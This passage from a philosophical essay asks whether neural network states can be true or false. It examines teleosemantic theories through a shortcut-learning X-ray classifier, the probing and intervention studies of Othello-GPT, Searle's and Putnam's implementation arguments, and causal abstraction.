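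These philosophers disagree about which part of the history matters. For Fred Dretske, a state represents what it indicated during learning, if learning gave the state control over behaviour because it indicated that. For Ruth Millikan, a state represents the condition under which whatever uses it has succeeded by doing so. Snapping helped frogs when it brought in food, so the frog's state represents food, and a pellet makes it false. Karen Neander looks instead at the mechanism that produces the state. Evolution shaped the frog's eye to respond to small dark moving things, so the state represents a small dark moving thing, and a pellet doesn't make it false. Nicholas Shea asks which correlation explains how a system succeeds at its task, though he also allows content based on structural likeness, as in a map. Landau and Keren note that he counts learning and design, as well as evolution,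 as sources of function.

For a classifier, training takes the place of natural selection. Let z be the network's score for an image, p = σ(z) the resulting probability, and y the label, which is 1 for "pneumonia" and 0 otherwise. The usual measure of error is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

and its rate of change with respect to z is simply p − y. Suppose an image from a portable scanner has the label 1 and the network outputs 0.3. Then p − y is −0.7, and the training program adjusts the weights so as to raise the score. This strengthens the effect of whatever in the image was already pushing the score up, whether that was a shadow on the lung or a metal token. After thousands of images, the network has a state P that controls the output because it went with the label.

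If every positive training image came from one collection, as in the set DeGrave and colleagues built, Dretske's account does not settle what P represents, because P indicated the collection, the label and the disease throughout learning. On Neander's account, P would seem to represent the marks that training tuned the network to pick out, so it would not be false when it responds to an image of a healthy patient taken on a portable scanner. On Millikan's account, what P represents depends on who uses it. If only the training program ever did, success meant matching the label, but if doctors rely on P and hospitals keep it for that reason, success means finding pneumonia.

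Shea's account allows different states in one network to have different contents. An early state might represent that the image comes from a portable scanner, while P, which training rewarded for matching the label, represents that the image would get the label. I think this is the most plausible treatment of shortcuts, because it separates a state's content from the evidence that causes it. Suppose a doctor sees the name of the intensive care unit on an X-ray and concludes from it that the patient has pneumonia. The doctor has formed the belief for a bad reason, but it is still a belief about pneumonia, not about the ward. If P is similar, it is false of most healthy patients X-rayed with portable scanners.

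### The label or the disease

The term p − y contains the label but nothing about the patient's lungs, so given the same image and label, training changes the weights in the same way whatever disease the patient has. This favours reading P as about the label. A defender of the disease reading can answer that hospitals keep such labels to record disease, so disease helps explain why P survived. Similarly, a child who learns the word "whale" from a teacher's approval ends up with beliefs about whales, not about approval. But the child later uses those beliefs in dealing with whales and can correct them there, whereas a classifier that never leaves the laboratory is corrected only by its labels.

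Fodor argued more generally that evolution cannot favour snapping at flies over snapping at small dark things if all the small dark things in the pond are flies, since the same frogs survive on either description. A common reply is that the flies helped the frogs survive because they were nutritious, not because they were dark. This is a real difference in what explains the frogs' survival, although it supports "food" better than "fly" as a description of what they snap at. The corresponding explanation for the classifier is that P survived because it matched the label.

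P may be capable of being false even if nothing settles whether it represents the disease or the label. Suppose that, of the 300 images that put the network into P, 172 show pneumonia and would get the label, 38 would get the label without showing pneumonia, 8 show pneumonia but would not get the label, and 82 have neither. On either reading, P is true of the 172 and false of the 82, and only the other 46 are in doubt. But this works only if we have already ruled out that P represents the use of a portable scanner. All but three of the images that put the network into P without showing pneumonia came from portable scanners, so P would be false of at most three of the 82 on that reading too.

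### The same network by chance

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact physical duplicate of himself. This duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks as Davidson did but has no evolutionary or personal past. If content comes from history, it seems that nothing Swampman thinks can be true or false. A random number generator could likewise, in principle, produce the same 6,963,081 numbers that training gave one of the networks Zech and colleagues used. The chance network would give the same output as the trained one for every image, but if content comes from history, its state P would have no content. A copy of the trained network on another computer is different, because its numbers result from the training.

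Many people find this verdict hard to accept, since both networks would be equally useful in a clinic. Defenders of teleosemantics can accept it and point to other things whose status depends on their history. An accidental perfect duplicate of a banknote, for example, is not money. Human beliefs also seem to depend on more than what is inside the head, if Putnam was right about Twin Earth. Shea makes a partial concession. Landau and Keren report that he accepts that Swampman starts out without settled content, but thinks Swampman acquires it once he learns from feedback and some ways of acting become established because they succeed. A classifier's weights are usually fixed after training, so it cannot acquire content by learning while in use. But a hospital might keep the chance network because it works, and that would begin to give the network a history.

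Fodor's account avoids this difficulty because the two networks have the same dispositions, so P means the same in both. But on his account, training no longer helps to rule out the interpretation that P refers to the scanner.

### Dennett's coin-sorting machine

Daniel Dennett described a drinks machine that goes into a state Q when someone inserts a US quarter. A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts it into Q, and we call that a mistake. Suppose the machine goes to Panama, where the quarter-balboa also puts it into Q. If its new owner picked it to accept quarter-balboas, then Q has the function of detecting those, and going into Q for a US quarter is now the mistake, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks that there is no deeper fact about what Q really means, and that the same is true of our own states. Natural selection designed us much as engineers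 designed the machine, and where our history and use don't determine the content of a state, nothing inside us does either, so he concludes that human content is no more original than the machine's.

Similarly, an archivist who wants to separate portable scans from the rest might try several networks and keep this classifier because 288 of its 300 positive images are portable. If a healthy patient is scanned on a portable scanner, P is right for the archivist's purposes but wrong for a doctor's.

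Searle would reply that the machine's meaning comes only from its owners, while human minds have theirs intrinsically. A less demanding reply accepts Dennett's story about evolution. Natural selection is not a mind, so human content can be original even if selection produced it. A trained network falls somewhere in between. People chose the images and labels for a purpose, but the training program changed the weights without anyone deciding what P should mean. The archivist also does more than redescribe the network, because keeping one machine and discarding others for what they do is an event in the machine's history. Merely thinking of P as a scanner detector would not have the same effect. So I do not think Dennett shows that content depends on interpreters. He makes a better case that human content is sometimes as indeterminate as a machine's.

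### Does the theory presuppose a user?

A newer objection concerns how anything comes to represent in the first place. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, grants that natural selection involves no interpreter. But teleosemantics applies only to states that something downstream already uses to guide behaviour. According to Wu, a system organised that way already represents, so the theory cannot explain how anything first came to do so. Wu finds the same problem in Dretske's account, where a system must already have a suitable structure before learning can give its states a function.

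A defender of teleosemantics could respond that every explanation stops somewhere. Wu answers that genetics could take the gene for granted when explaining heredity, but one cannot explain the first replicator by assuming replication. The defender can say more about a classifier, because we know how it began. Before training, its weights were useless for the task, but its later layers already multiplied and added the outputs of the earlier ones. They "used" those outputs only in the sense that one gear uses another. Training then made some of those outputs matter to the classification because they correlated with the label, and no step required a state that already had content.

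Wu would probably object that such a description, like accounts based on mechanisms, does not explain why the resulting states count as representations and not merely as causes. The defender has to answer that representing consists in having a history of this kind, and Wu's argument does not refute that claim. Wu also says that teleosemantics may be right about what determines the content of a representation in a system that already has representations. The dispute over the label, the disease and the scanner is mostly about that question.

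One of Wu's conditions is harder for the classifier to meet. For the kind of representation the paper discusses, a mistake must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only in an observer's judgement. Errors changed the weights during training, but once the weights are fixed, the network can classify a thousand healthy patients as positive and nothing in it will change. However, a state can be false even if nothing in the system registers the error, so a machine can have true or false states without meeting this condition. Wu allows that weaker notions of representation have their uses.

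P does not respond to error, which counts against treating it as a belief. A doctor who believes that a patient has pneumonia may order another test and give up the belief if the result is negative. If the doctor learns that the fixed scanner is broken and that everyone had a portable scan that day, the doctor will stop treating the scanner as evidence. The classifier takes in only the image, so this information cannot affect P. Someone outside the network has to correct the scores, as Kina and Petersen did for the drains.

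## A network that tracks an Othello board

In the board game Othello, the rules and the list of moves so far determine exactly what is on each square, so researchers can compare a network's states with the actual board one square at a time. It is harder to say what the X-ray classifier's state represents, partly because disease, labels and scanners are only roughly correlated.

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the middle. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which squares.

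Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves. It is a small relative of the language models behind chatbots, but it predicts the next move instead of the next word. The researchers gave it no rules and no picture of the board. They represented each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc as a separate word, with nothing to indicate that D6 is next to E6. One version learned from 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random, and another from about 140,000 games between people. The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time and the second's 5.17 per cent, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

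Memorising games would not explain this. Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. It still predicted illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time on ordinary test games. Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that a network relying on a table of memorised sequences could not have done this, because its table would have no entries for games that began with C5.

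### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to tell from the network's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Their best probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe might recover the moves from the activations and work out the board itself. An untrained network's activations also depend on the moves, yet the same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time on that network, so training must have made the board much easier to read.

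These probes were themselves small networks. Linear probes, which only multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results, were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. With these labels, accuracy reached 99.6 per cent, compared with about 75 per cent for "black", "white" and "empty".

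The labels matter because a linear probe cannot multiply two variables together. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The colour of the disc is then m × t, where +1 is black and −1 is white. If the activations contain m and t separately, a linear probe can read off m but not the colour. It can still identify the empty squares, which make up about half the board over a whole game, and it would get about half of the rest right by chance, for an overall accuracy of about 75 per cent.

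To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations in small steps until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board allowed five legal moves, for example, they took the network's top five predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The average number of errors would have been 2.68 if the predictions had stayed the same, but it was 0.12 after the intervention. On another 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

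Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply pushing each layer's activations in the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty". Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors on average, and removing a disc left 0.02.

### Later tests

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises several years of work on the network with a two-step account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. It also reports that the linear code appears even in a network with a single layer and is stronger in deeper ones.

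The two-step account does not fit every position. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often worked out the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that it then uses a simpler method, since an empty square late in the game is quite likely to be a legal move. Yet changing a disc in late positions still changed the predictions to suit the altered board, with 0.112 errors on average. The network probably combines several methods, so its predictions depend only partly on the board.

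In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. After training on all the random games, each model made an illegal top prediction less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, these models failed between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent of the time, and models trained on the games between people failed between 22 and 37 per cent of the time. Models already trained on ordinary text often did worse than models trained from scratch.

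Yuan and Søgaard also wanted evidence that does not rely on probes, which can pick up accidental correlations. They looked for a matrix W that maps one model's activations F₁ to another's, F₂, by minimizing ‖WF₁ − F₂‖. The models matched with an accuracy of up to 99 per cent, even when the procedure had no matched pairs to learn from. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence that language models learn the layout of the board than the earlier work provided. That claim seems too strong, because models trained on the same lists of moves could resemble each other just by learning the same facts about the lists. The interventions are better evidence, since they show what a particular change in the activations does.

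A 2024 study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe, had a less favourable result. It draws on the Myhill–Nerode theorem about formal languages, under which two sequences lead to the same state if they allow exactly the same continuations. So if two lists of Othello moves lead to the same board with the same player to move, a model should make the same predictions from then on. Vafa and colleagues applied such tests to games, navigation and logic puzzles, and found that models that did well on the usual tests differed in how coherent their internal models were. A low rate of illegal moves therefore does not show that a network tracks the board consistently.

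### One disc and three criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activation represents a property if it meets three criteria. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

Suppose Black plays D6 and White replies E6. Black now has discs on D4, D5 and D6, White has discs on E4, E5 and E6, and it is Black's turn. Li and colleagues illustrate their method by changing E6 from white to black. In this position, that change would have the following effect.

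| Disc on E6 | Black's legal moves |
|---|---|
| White | F3, F4, F5, F6, F7 |
| Black | E3, F3, F4, F5, F6 |

F7 is legal only because it traps the white disc on E6. If that disc were black, F7 would trap nothing, but E3 would trap the discs on E4 and E5.

Yetman, whose first condition is nearly identical to Harding's, uses mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), which measures how much knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. Suppose E6 is equally likely to be black or white, so that H(X) is 1 bit, and a probe identifies either colour correctly 99.6 per cent of the time. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.96 bits about the disc. This criterion is easy to meet, since even a written list of the moves carries the whole bit. Wu notes that a system can have high mutual information with something without having any state that represents it.

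If the network uses this state to make predictions, changing it should remove F7 from the top five and bring in E3. A network that ignored the change would make two errors. Othello-GPT's averages of 0.12 and 0.10 errors show that it generally responds correctly. However, the researchers had to repeat the change in later layers. In one example, the layer after the first intervention changed the disc back because it also drew on activations from earlier moves, which the researchers had not changed.

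*Misrepresentation.* After a successful intervention, the network is in the state that normally goes with a black disc on E6, and its predictions are right for a board with a black disc there, but the disc in the actual game is white. When the thermostat's contact stuck, defining knowledge as correlation let us say only that its "on" state had become less informative. We can say more about Othello-GPT because its later layers rule out F7 and allow E3, and these responses would be correct only if the disc were black. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three criteria to a small circuit that compares pairs of inputs. When the circuit treats two different inputs as the same, this misrepresentation helps explain its wrong answer.

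Someone might object that the error in Othello-GPT exists only because researchers tampered with it. The network seems to make mistakes without interference too, since in some positions Nanda and colleagues could not read the whole board correctly from any layer. But the probes may be at fault rather than the network. A more convincing case would be an illegal prediction that would have been legal on the board decoded by the probe. The version trained on games between people would be a good place to look, because it predicts an illegal move about 5% of the time.

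### Does a representation have to be able to be wrong?

Yetman would drop the third criterion. Harding includes it because representing things correctly should explain a system's success and misrepresenting them should explain its failure. Yetman answers that whether they do depends on how the system uses the representation. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, while a map that shows only the highways correctly will serve a driver who keeps to them. Since neither accuracy nor inaccuracy explains success or failure alone, he sees no need for a test of representation to mention misrepresentation.

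His examples show that errors need not lead to failure. But Harding's criterion requires only that error be possible, and the examples don't show that a representation might be incapable of error. The map with the wrong side streets, for instance, misrepresents those streets.

In a footnote, Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state that cannot misrepresent, because it is factive, and that nobody would conclude from this that it does not represent. This objection fails because the requirement that a state can be false applies to kinds of state, not to every individual state. The belief that 84 is divisible by two meets it because other beliefs can be false. Nobody can know that E6 is black when it is white, but a knower can have the same kind of state about E6 and be wrong.

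*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls Harding's third criterion redundant for a different reason. To test whether a model uses its internal representation of a statement's truth, researchers must already switch the representation from true to false and see what changes. The same is true of E6, because the intervention that tests whether the representation is used also produces the error. Laboratory tests may therefore not need a separate criterion for misrepresentation, even if knowledge requires that misrepresentation be possible.

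Without the third criterion, Yetman's account would probably count some states that cannot be false in any definite way. He counts a state as a representation if it carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so makes the system's behaviour towards the feature robust, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A thermostat's "on" state arguably meets these conditions both for the temperature of the room and for the temperature of the air at its sensor. A candle under the thermostat would again make it wrong about the room and right about the air at the sensor. Yetman explicitly leaves aside how a representation gets its content, so this is no objection to his argument that language models have representations, but it matters for knowledge.

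He also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. He argues that a representation should explain behaviour across a range of tasks, just as a map of Toronto should help its owner get from anywhere in the city to anywhere else. Beliefs have this range of uses. A person who believes that E6 is black can use the belief to choose a good move, correct a friend's score or notice that someone has cheated. The studies of Othello-GPT show its board states contributing only to predictions of the next move. The states do more than store information, since they guide what the network does, but they play only a small part of the role of a belief.

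### Matching structure

The correlation between E6 and the activations is one possible source of content. On another view, a state represents things whose structure it shares, as a map does. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes this match as a mapping f that preserves relations. If two internal states a and b stand in relation R, then f(a) and f(b) stand in a corresponding relation S. R and S may be different kinds of relation. In a rat's brain, for example, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together, so joint activity can correspond to distance.

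Such matches are too common to be enough for representation. Distances between patterns in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog would not represent the asteroids. Supporters of the structural account therefore require that the system exploit the match. Williams splits this requirement into two conditions: later processing must be sensitive to the internal relation, and the system's success must depend on how closely that relation matches the thing represented.

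Othello-GPT has two matches of this kind. Li and colleagues plotted the weights of their probes and found that the weights for neighbouring squares lay near each other in a rough grid, like the board. The interventions changed one square at a time and did not disturb the grid, so they do not show that later layers respond to its shape, and the grid may be of no use to the network.

The other match is between possible states of the network and possible boards. If f pairs an internal state x with board b, the network in state x should predict the legal moves on b, and changing x into a state paired with another board b′ should change the predictions to the legal moves on b′. The interventions had this effect. The network exploits this match, because its predictions depend on the internal state and are correct when that state corresponds to the actual board.

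Structure alone does not settle what the network's states represent. Goldstein and Levinstein note that several sets of things can stand in the same relations, and Othello provides an example. Reflecting the board in the diagonal from A1 to H8 swaps E6 with F5 and D6 with F4. It leaves the starting position unchanged and turns every legal game into another legal game. If we relabel all the squares to match, the network's states therefore fit the reflected boards as well as the real ones, and the state for E6 would represent F5. The state's connection with the moves rules this out. The word "E6" in the input helps produce the state, and the state affects whether the network predicts moves that would trap a disc on E6.

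### A board or a list of moves?

Williams also warns that a match with the world may be a by-product of a match with something else. A language model's patterns of activation for colour words resemble the relations between colours, but so may the patterns in how people use those words. The model could then rely on the patterns of word use without representing anything about colours. He proposes testing this by strengthening or weakening each match separately to see which matters more for the model's success.

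Whether an answer succeeds depends on what the model was trained to do. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but most people had not heard and still wrote that it was Warsaw. Answering "Warsaw" would be a success for a model trained only to predict text, but a failure for one trained to give true answers. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move in a list, so perhaps its states are about lists of moves and not about boards.

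Compare two candidates for what the state represents:

1. There is a black disc on E6.
2. The moves so far are ones that, by the rules, leave a black disc on E6.

In a correctly played game, these are always true together or false together. Williams's test therefore cannot work here, because he notes that it requires that one of the two matches can change without the other.

The network predicts suitable moves even for boards that no legal game can reach, which shows that it can handle squares in new combinations. This doesn't settle whether its states are about the squares. The result might seem to favour the first candidate, because no list of legal moves corresponds to such a board. But a supporter of the second candidate could reply that the state for each square represents a fact about the list, and that the intervention merely combines facts that no legal list could combine.

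The network's state more plausibly represents the position in the game, which the moves and the rules determine, than the discs on a physical board. The two can differ. If White plays E6 on a wooden board and somebody's sleeve turns the disc over, the position in the game stays the same, but a state about the wooden board would now be false. There is little evidence that the network's state is about a physical board, since the 20 million random games were never played on one. Even without a board, two people playing a game can have false beliefs about its position. Tracking the position also explains the network's success in training, because every legal move in the random games was equally likely and the position determined which moves were legal.

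Othello is therefore a poor guide to how a network represents facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The moves in a game fully determine the position on the board, but what people write about Poland does not determine its capital. Goldstein and Levinstein make a related point when they compare the rules of Othello to a grammar that allows some moves and forbids others. They doubt that modelling Othello is enough to show that a network can model physical processes.

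The state can be false despite this uncertainty. After the intervention, it represents a black disc on E6, but there is no black disc there in the game, and the moves don't leave one there. The state's subject differs between the two candidate readings, but it is true in the same cases on both.

### From an accurate map to a true claim

A map can be more or less accurate. A map of Toronto with correct highways and incorrect side streets is best described as partly true. But knowledge that something is the case does not come in degrees. A driver either knows that a certain road leads to the lake or does not, and cannot know it if the road leads elsewhere.

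The same applies to a representation of a whole Othello board. If it is right about 63 squares and wrong about E6, it is 98.4 per cent accurate, but the claim that every square is as represented is false. Most of the representation's parts are still true, and a person with such a picture of the board could know that D6 is black. Factivity depends on whether the representation divides into parts that each have a truth-condition. The representation in Othello-GPT seems to, because researchers can change the state for one square and the model's predictions then fit a board on which only that square has changed.

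The division is not always sharp. Activations vary continuously, and a probe outputs whichever of its three answers scores highest. Li and colleagues found their probes were less accurate about squares that had only just changed, and describe this as a period of uncertainty. A weak push towards "mine" might leave the state in between, with no clear effect on the predictions. In that case the network may have no definite claim about the square to get right or wrong.

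Even when the altered state is clear, it is probably best described as "E6 belongs to the player whose turn it is" rather than "E6 is black". The linear code distinguishes the current player's discs from the opponent's. The probes that read off black and white could themselves combine this distinction with whose turn it was, so their success does not show that the network does so. Like "it is raining here", the description can be true on one occasion and false on another. It is false, for example, when Black is to move and the disc on E6 is white.

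## A wall that runs a word processor, and a theorem about neural networks

Researchers had to pair patterns of activation with squares on a board before they could say that Othello-GPT has a state for a black disc on E6. Some philosophers think that a person with enough patience could pair the states of almost any object with any program, and so with almost any subject matter. If they are right, machine content is observer-relative, and a network's states are true or false only under someone's interpretation, as tea leaves are. John Searle gave two arguments that support this view. People often treat them as one argument, but they have different premises and need different answers.

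### The Chinese room

In 1980 Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any of the characters. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

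Many critics answered that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. After all, no single neuron in a Chinese speaker understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and do the work in his head. Nothing in the system would then be outside him, and he would still not understand a word. The critics can still say that the memorised program understands Chinese even though the man carrying it out doesn't, but they would need a separate argument for that.

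Other critics proposed putting the program in a robot with cameras and arms, so that the character for "tree" would have some connection with trees. Searle answered that the signals from the cameras would reach the man in the room as more meaningless characters. He also pointed out that by adding causal relations with the outside world, these critics had given up the claim he was attacking.

That last point limits what the Chinese room shows about content. Dretske, Millikan and Shea never held that running a program is enough for content. The X-ray classifier and its chance duplicate run the same program, but on a historical account only the classifier has content, so someone who holds such an account can accept Searle's conclusion that symbols are not enough for meaning. Understanding also takes more than having a truth-condition, so a machine could have false states without understanding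 anything.

### Searle's wall and Putnam's rock

The Chinese room argument assumes that the man is running a particular program. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle denied that physics determines even this. He wrote that the wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements has the same structure as WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s. If having the right structure is enough, the wall is running WordStar, and a big enough wall is running every program. Searle concluded that nothing is a 0, a 1 or a step in a program until somebody treats it as one. If the content of a state depends on which program the state belongs to, content depends on the observer too.

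Hilary Putnam had published a construction in 1988 that shows how such a mapping works. He applied it to finite automata, abstract machines that consist only of states and rules for moving between them. For example, a "blinker" alternates between two states, A and B, while a "fuse" goes from A to B and then stays in B. Suppose we record the complete physical state of a rock at four successive minutes and label the states r1 to r4. Putnam argued that all four are different, because light, heat and gravity from their surroundings keep changing ordinary objects, so they never return to exactly the same complete state.

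| Minute | Rock | Blinker | Fuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 | A | A |
| 2 | r2 | B | B |
| 3 | r3 | A | B |
| 4 | r4 | B | B |

If we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock goes through the states of the blinker in the right order. If we define A as r1 alone and B as everything else, the same rock is a fuse over the same four minutes. We could also say that A means "it is raining" and B means "it is dry". Someone who checks the weather before grouping the states can make the rock's states true every time or false every time.

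### Chalmers on implementation

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the rock passes through only one sequence of states, whereas the rules of an automaton also cover what would happen in other circumstances. If a cloud had passed over, the rock might have been in a fifth state, r5, which Putnam's grouping does not include. To implement the blinker, an object must reliably go from A to B and from B to A, whatever is happening around it.

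Chalmers saw that this demand is still too easy to meet. Suppose the rock contains a clock (any part that reliably runs through a series of states) and a dial (any part that stays where it is set). For one setting of the dial, we can group the clock's states to match the blinker when it starts in A, and for another setting, we can group them differently to match the blinker when it starts in B. The transitions are now reliable, and the same method works for every automaton that takes no input.

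Chalmers therefore also required internal structure. He described programs as automata whose states are lists of values. A word processor's state, for example, includes the seventh letter of the text and the position of the cursor. To run such a program, an object must have a separate part for each item on the list, and the parts must affect one another as the rules prescribe. A wall that runs WordStar would need one region for the seventh letter and another for the displayed page, and changing only the first would have to make the second change to match. There is no reason to think that any wall has such regions, whereas engineers build computers to have them.

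### An AND gate that is also an OR gate

Chalmers's requirement still leaves some freedom in choosing labels. Suppose an electronic gate has two inputs and one output, each at either a high or a low voltage. The output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
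| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high counts as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so this is an AND gate. If high counts as 0, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. Both descriptions fit the parts of the gate and everything it would do under other inputs, so the causal facts give no reason to prefer either one.

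They do rule out many other descriptions. Even if we label each wire separately, one of the four rows always has a different output from the other three. The gate therefore cannot be an exclusive-or gate, which outputs 1 in two rows and 0 in the other two.

A state can also have a definite truth-condition even if nothing settles whether the device computes AND or OR. Suppose each of the gate's inputs is connected to a sensor that gives a high voltage while its door is shut. One engineer reads high as 1 and says that the gate computes "door 1 is shut and door 2 is shut". Another reads high as 0 and says that it computes "door 1 is open or door 2 is open". They agree that a high output indicates that both doors are shut and a low output that at least one is open. If a short circuit makes the output high while a door is open, both will say that the gate is wrong about the doors. The gate's content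 is derived, because the people who installed it gave it this job.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers who study neural networks have made the idea of implementation more exact. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* illustrates their definition with a test that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike in the sense that both match or both fail to match. A small circuit can do this. Its inputs are A₁ to A₄, and it computes three further values:

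- B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and otherwise 0.
- B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and otherwise 0.
- C is 1 if B₁ = B₂, and otherwise 0.

The paper compares this circuit with a small network built by hand. For inputs x₁ to x₄, the first two units of the network compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

and two more units do the same for x₃ and x₄. If x₁ and x₂ are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of the two units is positive. The pair (h₁, h₂) can therefore play the part of B₁, with a value of 1 when h₁ = h₂.

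Suppose the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1. The first pair differs and the second matches, so C is 0. If we then replace h₁ and h₂ with the values they have for some other input whose first pair matches, the corresponding change in the circuit sets B₁ to 1, which makes C equal to 1. If the network implements the circuit, its output must change in the same way.

In general, let τ translate states of the network L into states of the circuit H, and let ω pair each intervention i on the network with one on the circuit. The circuit is a causal abstraction of the network if

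τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention that ω covers. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change to the circuit and running that. This captures Chalmers's requirement about parts and about what would happen if things were different.

Trained networks rarely keep one variable in one group of units, so the definition allows researchers to recode a layer first. A reversible alignment map φ turns the layer's activations h into a new list of the same length. Researchers compute φ(h), replace some entries with those from another input, convert the list back into activations and run the remaining layers. When Atticus Geiger and colleagues studied a network trained on the matching test, they found no group of units that corresponded to B₁, but the circuit fitted after they rotated the space of activations, which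 is a simple linear map. How much the definition rules out depends on which other maps are allowed.

### The theorem

If every reversible map is allowed, it rules out very little. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
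2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. From every layer, some pattern of activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the steps of the algorithm in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

The proof relies on choosing φ to suit the algorithm. Because the activations in a layer identify the input, φ can recode them so that every entry of the new list identifies the input on its own. When researchers replace the entry for B₁ with one from another input, they get a combination that never arises naturally, so nothing yet determines which activations φ should pair with it. The combination contains enough information to work out the algorithm's answer, and infinitely many activation patterns produce that answer, so φ can pair the combination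 with one of them.

As in Putnam's argument, someone who already knows the right result chooses the grouping that produces it. But this mapping also gives the right results under interventions, which Putnam's did not. The theorem covers only interventions that copy values from other inputs, and only algorithms that give the same answers as the network, so it does not imply that an X-ray classifier runs WordStar. Even so, we can still credit a network for the matching test with a state for "the first two pictures match" or, under another map, with a state that merely records what the first picture was. Anyone who reads content off the algorithm would have to accept both.

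### How hard the maps were to find

A map can exist even if no one can find it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports that Sutter's group found it strikingly difficult to find such maps, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. Sutter and colleagues themselves describe a more mixed result.

They trained a small network on the matching test, where it was right more than 99 per cent of the time, and tried to fit three algorithms to it. One computes both B₁ and B₂, one computes only B₁ as a separate step, and one just stores the first input. They scored each map by how often the network gave the output the algorithm required after an intervention. For the two algorithms that compute B₁, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, but non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer. For the algorithm that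 stores the first input, every kind of map scored about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. With 1,280,000 training examples, the non-linear map scored at most 55 per cent even on those examples. With only 1,000, it scored above 99 per cent on them, which suggests that it could memorise a short list but was too small for the elaborate function described in the proof.

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate step, which records whether the person giving is the one named first or second. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet non-linear maps fitted the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, whose weights were still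 random. The most complex maps also scored over 80 per cent on the small matching network before it was trained. These results go beyond what the theorem proves, because it doesn't cover untrained networks, which do not solve the task.

The maps for the untrained language models worked on new sentences only when the names were familiar. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the map with one set of names and tested it with another, they found no map that worked for an untrained model. For the trained model, a non-linear map still scored perfectly and a linear one did reasonably well. During fitting, scores often stayed low for thousands of steps before jumping. The researchers also found no good map for one of five differently trained copies of a model, although that copy had learned the task. So the claim that the maps could not be learned is true of the algorithm that stores the first input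 and of the untrained model with new names, but not of the experiments as a whole.

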